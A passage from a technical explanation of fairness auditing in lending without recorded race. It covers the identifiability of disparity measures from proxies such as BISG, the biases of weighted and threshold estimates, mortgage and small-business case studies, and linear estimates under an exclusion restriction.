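Under the labelling that favours a, 64 members of a would repay and the lender approves 55 of them, a true positive rate of 86%. For b the figures are 30 out of 66, or 45%. Under the other labelling, the lender approves 41 of the 80 repayers in a (51%) and 44 of the 50 in b (88%). Demographic disparity is the same in both cases, but every measure that involves repayment changes sign:

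| Gap (a minus b, in points) | Labelling that favours a | Labelling that favours b |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | +10 | +10 |
| Equal opportunity gap | +40 | −37 |
| True negative rate gap | +44 | −68 |
| Positive predictive value gap | +33 | −23 |
| Negative predictive value gap | +45 | −76 |

The second part of Proposition 2 gives a general condition. The equal opportunity gap and the true negative rate gap are both unidentifiable if, for some set of proxy values covering more than a zero share of applicants,

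0 < P(Ŷ = ŷ, Y = y | Z = z) < 1 for every combination of ŷ and y, and 0 < P(A = a | Z = z) < 1

So the neighbourhood must contain both groups, as before, and must also contain approved repayers, rejected repayers, approved defaulters and rejected defaulters.

The unknown denominators complicate the proof, because changing labels at random could alter both the number of repayers in each group and the number of approvals, and the two effects might cancel out. Kallus and colleagues avoid this by swapping the labels of approved repayers from b with those of rejected repayers from a. Each group then has as many repayers as before, but more of those in a are approved, so a's true positive rate goes up and b's goes down.

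### Predictive values and equalized odds

Swapping Y and Ŷ does not change the condition above, so a neighbourhood that meets it leaves the predictive value gaps undetermined too. Each measure has its own exchange of labels, which raises the gap and keeps the denominators fixed:

| Measure | Member of b | Exchanges labels with a member of a | What stays fixed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | Approved | Rejected | Applicants |
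| Equal opportunity gap | Approved, would repay | Rejected, would repay | Repayers |
| True negative rate gap | Rejected, would default | Approved, would default | Defaulters |
| Positive predictive value gap | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Approvals |
| Negative predictive value gap | Rejected, would default | Rejected, would repay | Rejections |

The table also shows that the condition in Proposition 2 is stronger than necessary for any one measure. The exchange for the equal opportunity gap involves only repayers, so a mixed neighbourhood with approved and rejected repayers is enough, whether or not anyone there would default.

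Equalized odds is a yes-or-no property, so an auditor who cannot determine the two error-rate gaps may still be able to establish that they are not both zero, if no population that fits the data has two zero gaps. The auditor cannot do this in the running example. Suppose that group a's 70 members in the high-income neighbourhood are 40 approved repayers, 14 rejected repayers, 6 approved defaulters and 10 rejected defaulters, and that its 30 members in the low-income neighbourhood bring its total of each kind to half the population's total. (Some of these halves are not whole people, but the 100 applicants in each neighbourhood stand for an unlimited number.) The two groups then have the same make-up, and so the same rates of everything. The two datasets therefore fit a lender that satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive values, as well as a lender that violates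 all three.

### Proxies that predict perfectly

In the table with the free number x, the range of x is as wide as the smallest of the four totals in the margins. In the high-income neighbourhood the totals are 73, 27, 70 and 30, so x can vary by 27, from 43 to 70. If any of the four totals is zero, x cannot vary at all. That happens when everyone in the neighbourhood belongs to the same group, or when the lender makes the same decision about all of them.

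Demographic disparity is therefore identifiable if and only if the proxy determines either the group or the decision at every proxy value, except possibly at values that together cover a zero share of applicants. Which of the two it determines can differ from one value to another. For example, if a lender rejects everyone in some mixed neighbourhoods and varies its decisions only in neighbourhoods where a single group lives, the auditor can still compute the disparity.

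Proposition 3 of Kallus and colleagues gives the corresponding result for the measures that involve repayment. If, at almost every proxy value, either everyone belongs to the same group or everyone has the same combination of decision and outcome, then only one joint distribution fits the two datasets. All the disparity measures are then identifiable, because each can be calculated from that distribution. For example, if everyone in a neighbourhood belongs to group a, then the people there with any given combination of decision and outcome must all belong to a. If instead everyone in the neighbourhood has the same combination, then the members of each group there must have it too.

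The conditions of the two propositions together cover every case for demographic disparity but not for the error-rate gaps, although Kallus and colleagues present them as exact opposites for both. For these gaps, Proposition 2 applies where all four combinations of decision and outcome occur, and Proposition 3 applies where only one does. Neither applies to a neighbourhood where the lender approves everyone but only some of the borrowers would repay, a situation an automated model can easily produce.

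Surname and address rarely come close to determining a person's race. In the earlier example of people named Jones in one ZIP code, no group had a majority. Some surnames and some segregated areas do produce probabilities near 0 or 1, and people with those surnames or addresses add little uncertainty, but a lender's other applicants still leave the disparity undetermined.

A proxy that determines both the decision and the outcome is even less plausible in lending. If address and surname perfectly predicted who would repay, lenders could use them to avoid all defaults.

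Two case studies by Kallus and colleagues suggest how far real proxies fall short. One uses American mortgage records from 2011 and 2012, which include race, so the results can be checked. The primary dataset is a sample of 14,903 applications from white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. The proxies are the applicant's county, income or both. The records contain no surnames, so the study could not test BISG itself. None of the proxies was very informative about who would obtain a mortgage. County was more informative about race than income was, and adding income to county barely helped. For every choice of proxy, the possible disparities between each racial group and the rest covered a wide range that included both the true value and zero.

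The other study concerns warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients. The decision is whether a dosing formula recommends a high dose, and the true outcome is whether the patient needs one. The researchers had data on 4,891 patients and used as proxies two genes whose variants are strongly related to both race and the required dose. These genes were enough to show that, among patients who need a high dose, the formula recommends one less often to Asian patients than to others. Adding the patients' current medicines as a proxy showed that this rate is higher for Black patients than for the rest. But even with both the genes and the medicines, the researchers could not tell whether the rate was higher for white or for Black patients.

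Imperfect proxies can therefore reveal the direction of some disparities. The warfarin data are unusually favourable, though, because few lenders have applicant data as closely tied to both race and repayment as these genes are to race and dosage.

### When the auditor can run the model

A perfect proxy is easier to obtain in practice when the decision is automated. Suppose the lender uses a fixed model with no random element and no human override, the auditor has a copy of it, and the auxiliary dataset contains each person's group and every input the model needs. The auditor can run the model on the auxiliary records to get each person's decision, then calculate demographic disparity directly from the decisions and recorded groups. In terms of the earlier result, the model's inputs are the proxy Z, and each value of Z determines the decision.

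Chen and colleagues describe a simple policy of this kind, where the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and no one in the low-income one. Of the 100 members of group a, 70 live in the high-income neighbourhood, so the group's approval rate is 70%, while group b's is 30%. The demographic disparity is exactly 40 points. Swapping labels within a neighbourhood cannot change it, because everyone there received the same decision.

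The model does not help in the same way with repayment. Suppose that 80% of applicants in the high-income neighbourhood and 50% in the low-income one would repay. These rates are averages over both groups. Among the high-income applicants, for example, 80% could mean that 71% of a and all of b would repay, or that all of a and 33% of b would. The following two labellings give the smallest and the largest possible equal opportunity gap:

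| | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| High-income repayers from a (all approved) | 50 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| High-income repayers from b (all approved) | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Low-income repayers from a (all rejected) | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Low-income repayers from b (all rejected) | 20 of 70 | 50 of 70 |
| True positive rate of a | 50 of 80, or 62.5% | 70 of 70, or 100% |
| True positive rate of b | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 60, or 17% |
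| Equal opportunity gap | 2.5 points | 83 points |

In the column with the smallest gap, most of b's repayers live in the neighbourhood where the lender approves everyone, even though most members of b live in the other one. In the column with the largest gap, every repayer in a has a loan, but only one in six repayers in b does. The gap can take any value between 2.5 and 83 points. So even an auditor who knows the model perfectly cannot tell a lender that treats creditworthy members of both groups almost equally from one that excludes most creditworthy members of b.

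The auditor learns that the gap favours a, which means this lender violates equalized odds. But this conclusion depends on the repayment rates. If 70% of high-income applicants would repay instead of 80%, the lowest possible gap would be −3 points, and the auditor could no longer tell which group the gap favours.

The other measures that involve repayment are also undetermined. With the original repayment rates, the true negative rate gap can be anywhere from −100 to +50 points, the positive predictive value gap from −29 to +67 and the negative predictive value gap from −71 to +71. The predictive value gaps are somewhat simpler to analyse than the error-rate gaps, because the auditor can run the model to find how many people from each group the lender approves and rejects, and these counts are the denominators. The numerators still depend on who would repay in each group.

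The exchange argument settles this case, which falls between Propositions 2 and 3. If the lender approves everyone in a mixed neighbourhood, exchanging the group labels of a repayer from b and a defaulter from a gives group a one more approved repayer and b one fewer. As long as the lender rejects some repayers elsewhere, at least one group's true positive rate must change. Group a's rate can only rise and b's can only fall, so the changes cannot offset each other. A fixed model therefore leaves the equal opportunity gap undetermined unless a further condition holds, such as the lender rejecting no repayers.

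Measuring demographic parity and measuring equal opportunity therefore require different evidence. Demographic parity depends only on the model and the distribution of its inputs in each group, and an auditor can study both without repayment data. Equal opportunity also depends on how repayment differs between groups among people with the same inputs. An auditor can't learn this from the model, however much access they have, because the model gives people with the same inputs the same prediction regardless of their group.

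Demographic disparity can still be identified when the model includes a random element. Suppose the program approves people with certain inputs 60% of the time, by a random draw. The inputs then no longer determine the decision, and the two datasets alone would not identify the disparity. But an auditor who has read the code also knows that the draw ignores group, so people with the same inputs have the same chance of approval in both groups. The auditor can then average these chances over each group's inputs. This may not work if a loan officer can overrule the model, because the auditor cannot inspect the officer's reasons as they can inspect the code.

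### When the auxiliary data lack some inputs

Few public datasets contain everything that a lender's model uses. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) gives the example of a bank that knows its customers' savings and occupation but not their ethnicity, and a public dataset that records occupation and ethnicity but not savings. The auditor can work out how savings and ethnicity each vary with occupation. But to test a model that uses both savings and occupation for ethnic disparities, the auditor would also need to know how savings differ between ethnic groups within the same occupation, and neither dataset contains that.

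In such a case only the shared variables can act as the proxy, and they may not determine the decision even if the complete inputs do. Suppose, in the running example, that the lender approves everyone whose savings exceed a fixed amount, and that 73 applicants in the high-income neighbourhood and 27 in the low-income one pass this test. The census tables list neighbourhood and group but not savings. Even an auditor who knows the rule exactly still has only the table from the start of this section, with x free. The populations with disparities of 0, 10 and 38 points all fit again. Exchanging labels now means assuming different savings for the members of a and b.

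The more often the missing input changes a decision, the less precisely the auditor can determine the disparity. Suppose the lender approves 98 of the 100 high-income applicants and 2 of the 100 low-income ones, and the few exceptions depend on savings. Group a then receives between 68 and 70 of the high-income approvals and between 0 and 2 of the low-income ones, so the demographic disparity lies between 36 and 44 points, which is close enough for most purposes. The range is much wider when the missing input splits people with the same recorded characteristics more evenly between approval and denial. For a lender, the missing input is likely to be credit history, which strongly affects its decisions and is not included in census tables.

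*Beyond Internal Data* calculates fairness measures over all the joint distributions that agree with the separate datasets, which gives a range instead of a single value. To narrow that range for demographic disparity, an auditor can look for auxiliary data with more of the model's inputs. But for equal opportunity, even a complete set of inputs can leave a range as wide as the one from 2.5 to 83 points.

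## Assuming that decisions do not depend on group once the proxies are known

The two datasets in the running example are consistent with a demographic disparity of 0 points and with one of 38. To report a single number, an auditor must add an assumption that rules out every population but one. The usual assumption is **conditional independence**, which means that among people with the same proxies, decisions and true outcomes are unrelated to group. In the example, members of a and b who live in the same neighbourhood would then get loans equally often and repay equally often. McCartan and colleagues point out that auditors who use BISG probabilities in the standard way rely on an assumption of this kind, whether or not they state it. Conditional independence makes every disparity measure identifiable, but it is rarely plausible in lending, and one popular method gives wrong results even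 when it holds.

### How the assumption leaves one population

In symbols, conditional independence means that for every combination of decision, outcome, group and proxy,

P(Ŷ = ŷ, Y = y, A = α | Z = z) = P(Ŷ = ŷ, Y = y | Z = z) × P(A = α | Z = z)

The primary dataset gives P(Ŷ, Y | Z) and the auxiliary dataset gives P(A | Z). Their product is the only joint distribution that fits both the data and the assumption, so each measure has a single value. This argument is the full proof of Proposition 4 of Kallus and colleagues.

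In the running example, the auditor splits every kind of applicant 70 to 30 between a and b in the high-income neighbourhood, and 30 to 70 in the low-income one. Of the 65 approved repayers in the high-income neighbourhood, for example, 45.5 go to a and 19.5 to b. Adding up the two neighbourhoods gives the following population:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 51.5 | 33.5 |
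| Approved, would default | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Rejected, would repay | 19.5 | 25.5 |
| Rejected, would default | 21.3 | 33.7 |

The auditor can now calculate everything:

| | Group a | Group b | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 59% | 41% | +18 |
| True positive rate | 73% | 57% | +16 |
| True negative rate | 73% | 82% | −9 |
| Positive predictive value | 87% | 82% | +5 |
| Negative predictive value | 52% | 57% | −5 |

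For demographic disparity, the auditor only has to assume that decisions are unrelated to group among people with the same proxies. For the other measures, the decision and the true outcome must be jointly unrelated to group, which is a stronger condition than each being unrelated to group separately. Suppose a neighbourhood has 50 members of each group, and in both groups 25 people would repay and 25 get a loan. Approval and repayment rates are then the same in both groups. But if the lender approves the 25 repayers in group a and the 25 defaulters in group b, the true positive rate is 100% for a and zero for b. Joint independence rules this out because it requires the lender to pick out repayers equally well in both groups.

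The distinction matters when the auditor can run the lender's model. The lender that approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and no one in the low-income one could have an equal opportunity gap anywhere from 2.5 to 83 points. Splitting the repayers in proportion to each neighbourhood's make-up gives a gap of 38 points. The auditor knows that this lender's decisions are unrelated to group within a neighbourhood, but the figure of 38 also requires assuming that neighbours from a and b would repay equally often.

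### The weighted estimate

Auditors do not usually fill in such tables. They get the same result by counting each person in every group in proportion to the group probabilities. The **weighted estimate** of group a's approval rate is

Σ P(A = a | Zᵢ) × Ŷᵢ / Σ P(A = a | Zᵢ)

where the sums run over all applicants. An approved applicant from the high-income neighbourhood adds 0.7 of an approval to a and 0.3 to b. Group a therefore receives 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2 approvals for its 100 members, and b receives 40.8. The weighted estimate of the disparity is 18.4 points, when the truth is 10. The estimated selection-rate ratio is 0.69 instead of 0.82, so a lender that passes the four-fifths rule of thumb appears to fail it.

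The same weights work for equal opportunity if the auditor applies them only to people who would repay. Group a then has 51.5 approvals among 71 repayers and group b has 33.5 among 59, which gives the gap of about 16 points in the table above. The example does not give a true equal opportunity gap to compare with this figure.

Chen and colleagues derived the error in the weighted estimate for any lender and any proxy, in their Theorem 3.1. With unlimited data, the weighted approval rate of a approaches

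E[P(A = a | Z) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Z)] / P(A = a)

where E is the average over all applicants. The true approval rate is

E[P(A = a, Ŷ = 1 | Z)] / P(A = a)

The two expressions differ only in how they count approved members of a at each proxy value. The true rate uses their actual share, while the weighted rate multiplies the share of members of a by the share of approvals. The actual share minus this product is the covariance between belonging to a and getting a loan, among people with the same proxies. The error in a's estimated rate is therefore

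−E[Cov(A = a, Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = a)

or minus the average within-proxy covariance, divided by the group's share of the population.

In the high-income neighbourhood, 49% of applicants are approved members of a, while the product is 0.70 × 0.73 = 51.1%, so the covariance is −0.021. In the low-income neighbourhood it is 0.06 − 0.30 × 0.27, which is also −0.021. Since a makes up half of all applicants, its estimated approval rate is 0.021 / 0.5, or 4.2 points, too high. The estimate for b is 4.2 points too low by the same reasoning, so the method overstates the disparity by 8.4 points.

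With two groups, the covariance at a given proxy value also equals P(A = a | Z) × P(A = b | Z) × D(Z), where D(Z) is a's approval rate minus b's among people with that proxy value. In both neighbourhoods D is −10 points, and 0.7 × 0.3 × (−10) gives the −2.1 points just found. The total error in the disparity is then

−E[P(A = a | Z) × P(A = b | Z) × D(Z)] / [P(A = a) × P(A = b)]

The formula shows that the weighted estimate overstates the disparity if members of b do better than their neighbours from a, as in the example, and understates it if they do worse. Differences in approval rates between neighbourhoods cause no error, however large they are. Under conditional independence, D is zero everywhere, so the weighted estimate is correct.

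### The threshold estimate

A more common method turns the probabilities into labels. The auditor chooses a cut-off of at least 0.5, assigns each person to the group whose probability exceeds it, and leaves out anyone who has no probability above it. The **threshold estimate** is the difference in approval rates between people labelled a and people labelled b.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor in the running example assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to group a and everyone in the low-income one to group b. The estimated disparity is 73% − 27% = 46 points, more than four times the true disparity. With a cut-off of 0.7 or above, nobody in either neighbourhood is assigned to a group, so there is no estimate.

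Chen and colleagues break down this error in their Theorem 3.3. Their formula has three terms, which reduce to two. The estimated approval rate of group a minus its true rate is

(share of people labelled a who belong to b) × W + (share of a's members who lack the label a) × B

Here W compares two sets of people who both have the label a. It is the approval rate of those who really belong to b minus the approval rate of those who really belong to a. B compares two sets of people who both belong to a, and is the approval rate of those with the label a minus the rate of those without it. Roughly speaking, W reflects differences within neighbourhoods and B differences between them. (Only roughly, because with many neighbourhoods everyone above the cut-off falls into one pool.)

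In the example, W is 80% − 70% = 10 points and B is 70% − 20% = 50 points. Three in ten of the people labelled a belong to b, and three in ten members of a lack the label a, so the estimate for a is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 18 points too high. The estimate for b is 18 points too low for the same reasons. The method therefore overstates the disparity by 36 points, of which 6 come from differences within neighbourhoods and 30 from differences between them.

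| | Approval rate of a | Approval rate of b | Disparity (points) | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 55% | 45% | 10 | 0.82 |
| Weighted estimate | 59.2% | 40.8% | 18.4 | 0.69 |
| Threshold estimate | 73% | 27% | 46 | 0.37 |

Conditional independence removes W but not B. If the lender approved 73% of each group in the high-income neighbourhood and 27% of each in the low-income one, the true disparity and the weighted estimate would both be 18.4 points, but the threshold estimate would still be 46. The threshold method counts members of a who live in the low-income neighbourhood as members of b, so its approval rate for a reflects only those members of a who live in the high-income one.

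A threshold estimate may even be incompatible with the data. For the lender that approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody else, the two datasets together imply a disparity of exactly 40 points, but the threshold estimate is 100. The weighted estimate is always compatible with the data if the probabilities are correct.

Raising the cut-off gives fewer people the wrong label, which reduces the weight on W, but it also leaves more members of each group without a label, which increases the weight on B.

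### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on American mortgage records from 2011 and 2012, which include race but not surnames. They used about 17 million applications and counted a loan as approved if the lender approved or issued it. The only proxy was the applicant's census tract, a small area for which the census publishes the racial make-up. They assigned each applicant probabilities equal to the racial shares of the tract's adult population. In one Alabama tract, these were 86% white, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander.

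The threshold estimates of approval rates were about right for white applicants but too low for Black and Hispanic applicants, so they overstated both disparities. The overstatement grew as the researchers raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.9. The share of applicants left out because they had no label also rose, from 6.5% at 0.5 to 63% at 0.9. At 0.9, the method compares white applicants from almost entirely white tracts with Black applicants from almost entirely Black ones.

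The weighted estimates instead understated the disparities. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, the reverse of the running example.

The same differences between neighbours also lowered the threshold estimates, but differences between tracts raised them by more. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts dominated by their own group had lower approval rates than members of the same group elsewhere. Those tracts also tended to have lower incomes. Chen and colleagues think this pattern largely explains why earlier studies found that BISG overstated disparities when the analyst assigned each person to one group.

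A cut-off of 0.5 gave the smallest error of the three because two errors with opposite signs partly offset each other in these data. They might not do so at another lender, so the small error is a poor reason to choose that cut-off. The pattern also generalises poorly across groups. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the threshold method could overstate or understate the disparity with white applicants, while the weighted method understated it only very slightly. These applicants were more likely to live in racially mixed areas, and their incomes and status were closer to those of white applicants.

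An insurance study isolates the error that comes from differences between neighbourhoods. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) linked 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, to the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. Everyone of the same age and sex in a ZIP code has the same premium in these data, so the premium does not depend on race once those three are known. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by reported race, and $3.42 higher when the researchers instead gave each voter the most probable race based on name and address.

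Mislabelling can narrow a gap, because mixing up members of two groups at random makes the groups look more alike. To isolate this effect, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported race, and the gap between the labelled groups fell to $1.71. In the real data, the locations of the mislabelled people more than offset this effect. White people whom the method labels Black tend to live in areas with many Black residents, and if premiums are high there, these errors increase the estimated gap.

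### Small-business loans

Small-business borrowers have not usually had to state their race, but many have a photograph online. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards each application to several lenders. They found LinkedIn photographs of about 12,000 applicants and classified them as Black or non-Black using image-recognition software and then manual review. This classification measures how others are likely to perceive a person's race, which may differ from how the person identifies. In a separate set of government-backed loans where borrowers had reported their race, the photograph-based and self-reported measures had a correlation of 0.87.

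The researchers also drew each applicant's label at random from the BISG probabilities instead of using a cut-off, so someone with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of the label "Black". On average, this gives the same answer as the weighted estimate.

| Approval rate | Non-Black applicants | Black applicants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race from photographs | 8.5% | 6.2% | 2.3 |
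| Race from BISG | 8.3% | 7.0% | 1.3 |

BISG understated the gap by 43%. It understated the gap between Black and white applicants by a similar proportion, giving 1.4 points compared with 2.5 from photographs.

Their breakdown of the errors allows a rough test of conditional independence. The approval rate was 6.7% for Black applicants whom BISG labelled non-Black and 8.7% for non-Black applicants whom it labelled Black. If the probabilities are correct and the labels are drawn at random from them, the two groups have the same mix of surnames and addresses, because a share q × (1 − q) of the people with probability q of being Black falls into each. Under conditional independence, the two groups should have the same approval rate. The difference of 2 percentage points suggests that race, or something related to it, mattered for approval among applicants with similar names and addresses.

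Education may partly explain who gets the wrong label. In the government-backed loans, BISG was more likely to miss Black borrowers with postgraduate degrees and those in richer areas. The Lendio sample is small and selective, since it covers only people whose LinkedIn profile matched their loan application. It is good evidence that the weighted method can miss a large part of a gap, but the 43% figure may not hold at other lenders.

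### When the assumption is credible

Conditional independence of decisions is most credible when the decision-maker sees only the recorded proxies. The clearest case is a program that uses no other inputs. Chen and colleagues simulated approvals that depended only on income and used the same income data as the proxy. As expected, the weighted estimate had no systematic error. McCartan and colleagues suggest a less mechanical case, in which a manager reviews job applications on paper. Since the manager never meets the applicants, race can affect the decision only through what is on the page.

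But the auditor must also have the information on the page. If the manager considers applicants' schools and the auditor has only names and addresses, the assumption can fail.

The assumption can fail even when a lender doesn't know applicants' race. A car lender looks at credit history, income and existing debts. If members of group a have longer credit histories than their neighbours from group b, the lender will approve them more often without considering race. Kallus and colleagues warn that the variables common to both datasets are usually too few to capture every link between group and outcome, so the assumption "may be too unrealistic in practice". Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, call it unsound in most fair-lending contexts, mainly because surname and address do not fully account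 for economic differences between racial groups. In their test on partly simulated mortgage data from Los Angeles, the weighted estimate of the ratio of Black to white approval rates had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points.

The assumption also fails by definition if the lender discriminates directly. Suppose loan officers turn down members of b more often than members of a with the same surname and address. Then D(Z) is positive, and the weighted estimate spreads the rejections over both groups in proportion to their probabilities. It captures the part of the disparity that comes from differences in surname and address, but misses the part between people who share both. An auditor who uses the estimate to look for unequal treatment of otherwise similar applicants therefore relies on an assumption that rules it out.

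A lender that knows how regulators measure race can widen the difference between the estimated gap and the true one. Greenwald and colleagues modelled a lender that gains more from lending to non-Black applicants, and fitted the model to the Lendio data. Without regulation, the true gap in approval rates is 4.4 points and the BISG estimate is 3.6. If regulators require equal approval rates as measured by BISG, the lender can comply by approving more people with high BISG probabilities of being Black, whatever their race. The measured gap falls to zero, but a true gap of 1.1 points remains. Among applicants with the same BISG probability, the gap is the same as without regulation.

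The assumption is even harder to defend for equal opportunity and the predictive value gaps, because it must then hold for repayment as well as decisions. Repayment may depend on savings, job security or help from relatives, and there is little reason to expect these to be the same for members of different groups who live in the same neighbourhood.

The assumption can fail badly for party registration. Using North Carolina's voter file, which records both race and party, McCartan and colleagues found that the most popular way of using BISG put the difference between Black and white voters' rates of Democratic registration at 24.1 percentage points, when it was 54.6. Black and white voters with the same surname on the same street often support different parties, but a method that relies on conditional independence assumes they register as Democrats at the same rate.

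An auditor cannot detect such a failure from the two datasets. In the running example, the weighted estimate is 18.4 points whether the true disparity is 0, 10 or 38.

### Why a better race predictor is not enough

A natural response to these errors is to predict race more accurately. This can help, but it does not solve the problem by itself.

The probabilities in the running example are already perfectly calibrated, yet the weighted estimate is 8.4 points too high because it depends on the probabilities among approved applicants. Among the 100 approved applicants, the probabilities add up to 59.2 members of a, when there are really 55. Among the 100 rejected applicants, they add up to 40.8, when there are 45. These errors cancel out over all applicants, so a calibration test on the whole population would not detect them. To get the disparity right, the auditor also needs probabilities that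 are correct on average among approved applicants, and cannot check this without knowing which group those applicants belong to.

Greenwald and colleagues make the same point algebraically. Even if BISG is right on average, the estimated approval rate is wrong whenever approval is correlated with BISG's prediction errors.

More accurate predictions do limit how large the error can be. In the error formula above, the approval gap between neighbours counts in proportion to

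E[P(A = a | Z) × P(A = b | Z)] / [P(A = a) × P(A = b)]

which is the share of the variation in group membership that the proxy leaves unexplained. With probabilities of 70% and 30% it is 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84, so a gap of 10 points between neighbours produces an error of 8.4. If surnames made it possible to sort the same applicants into two equal sets with probabilities of 95% and 5%, the factor would be 0.19. A gap of 10 points among people with the same proxies would then produce an error of only 1.9. The error disappears for certain only when the proxies determine group perfectly.

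But this gap can change when the proxies change, because the auditor is then comparing different people. A more accurate predictor can therefore make the estimate worse. In the previous section's population where both groups have an approval rate of 50%, the true disparity is zero. An auditor with no proxies would give every applicant a 50% chance of belonging to group a, and the weighted estimate would correctly be zero. If the auditor then learns everyone's neighbourhood, the predictions of group improve, but the estimate rises to 18.4 points.

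Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) found something similar with real loans. In *Imputing Race*, they compared seven methods on 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, a government scheme for small businesses during the pandemic, using borrowers who had reported their race. They assigned each borrower to the most probable group and estimated racial gaps in the rate of borrowing from financial technology firms. BISG with first names added classified individuals best overall, but it overstated the Hispanic–white gap by more than 40%, the worst result of the seven, and got the direction of the Black–Hispanic gap wrong. ZIP codes alone gave the best estimate of the Hispanic–white gap, although they were among the worst predictors of individual race.

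An estimate can also improve for the wrong reason. When Greenwald and colleagues added first names to BISG, the labels became somewhat better at predicting loan approvals. This was mostly because the non-Black applicants wrongly labelled Black now tended to be poorer, and so were less likely to get a loan, rather than because the method identified more Black applicants.

Information that explains why applicants with the same name and address receive different decisions is more useful than general accuracy. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) added contextual features to the race predictor and obtained better disparity estimates on home-loan and voter data, but it shows that an unbiased estimate still requires "mean-consistency, a calibration-like condition". The most recent predictor, *ℓBISG* (2026), performs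 about as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina without using census data on the race of people with each name. To estimate disparities from its probabilities, an auditor still needs an assumption about how outcomes relate to race, names and places.

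## Assuming that the proxy matters only through group membership

An auditor who distrusts conditional independence can use the same surnames under a different assumption. Conditional independence means that the lender approves people with the same surname and address equally often, whatever their group. McCartan and colleagues instead propose the **exclusion restriction**, under which people who share a group, a place and any other recorded traits have the same approval rate, whatever their surname. In their example about party registration, white voters named Smith would be just as likely to favour a given party as white voters named Thomas in the same area.

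In symbols, with S for surname and G for place and other recorded traits, the restriction is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = α, G = g, S = s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = α, G = g)

for every group α, place g and surname s. Group can now affect the decision directly, so the auditor no longer has to assume away the unequal treatment of neighbours. But the auditor has to believe that names themselves make no difference.

### Two surnames in one neighbourhood

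Suppose that two surnames are equally common among the applicants in one neighbourhood. Group b includes 90% of the applicants with the first surname and 20% of those with the second. The lender approves 52% of all applicants with the first surname and 66% of all those with the second.

Let r_a and r_b be the approval rates of the two groups in this neighbourhood. Each surname's approval rate is an average of the two, weighted by the surname's group shares:

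52 = 0.1 × r_a + 0.9 × r_b

66 = 0.8 × r_a + 0.2 × r_b

Both equations are cases of the accounting identity, which always holds. The exclusion restriction lets the auditor use the same r_a and r_b in both. Without it, each surname would have its own pair of rates, making four unknowns. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 14 = 0.7 × (r_a − r_b), so the gap is 20 points. The approval rates are 70% for a and 50% for b.

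The auditor plots each surname's approval rate against the probability that someone with that surname belongs to b, then draws a straight line through the two points. The auditor extends the line to a probability of 0, where everyone would belong to a, and to a probability of 1, where everyone would belong to b. With many surnames, the auditor fits the line by regression, so the result is called a **linear estimate**.

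The weighted estimate from the same figures is 64.4% for a and 54.5% for b, a gap of only 9.9 points. The two assumptions describe different populations:

| Approval rate | Conditional independence | Exclusion restriction |
|---|---|---|
| First surname, group a | 52% | 70% |
| First surname, group b | 52% | 50% |
| Second surname, group a | 66% | 70% |
| Second surname, group b | 66% | 50% |
| Overall gap (a minus b, in points) | 9.9 | 20 |

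Both populations fit the data exactly.

When the exclusion restriction holds, the approval gap in a neighbourhood is the same for every surname. It then follows from the error formula that the weighted estimate equals the true gap multiplied by the share of the variation in group membership that surnames explain. Here that share is 49.5%, so the weighted estimate is 9.9 points when the true gap is 20.

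The threshold estimate also falls short. With a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor labels everyone with the first surname as b and everyone with the second as a, which gives a gap of 66 − 52 = 14 points. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) show in *ℓBISG* that the shortfall in this case is the true gap multiplied by the sum of two error rates, the share of people labelled a who belong to b and the share labelled b who belong to a. These rates are 20% and 10%, so the shortfall is 30% of the true 20-point gap, or 6 points.

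### The general equations and the rank condition

For any number of groups and surnames, the exclusion restriction gives

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s, G = g) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = α, G = g) × P(A = α | S = s, G = g)

where the sum runs over the groups α. The primary dataset supplies the left-hand side, and BISG supplies the last factor. Each place therefore has one equation per surname and one unknown per group. There are thousands of surnames and only a handful of groups, so the large number of surnames, which makes most statistical problems harder, helps here.

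The group probabilities form a matrix with a row for each surname and a column for each group. By Theorem 3.1 of McCartan and colleagues, the equations have a single solution, and so the groups' approval rates are identifiable, if and only if this matrix has rank equal to the number of groups and keeps that rank when the auditor adds the surnames' approval rates as an extra column.

The first part requires as many surnames with linearly independent group probabilities as there are groups. With two groups, any two surnames with different probabilities are enough. With three groups, three surnames may not be enough. If their probabilities are (80%, 10%, 10%), (10%, 80%, 10%) and (45%, 45%, 10%), the third set is the average of the first two, so the auditor has only two independent equations for three unknowns.

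The second part requires the equations to be consistent. In the example, suppose that half of the applicants with a third surname belong to b. The group rates then imply that the lender approves 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60% of them. If it actually approves 55%, no pair of group rates fits all three surnames, and the auditor has to drop or relax an assumption.

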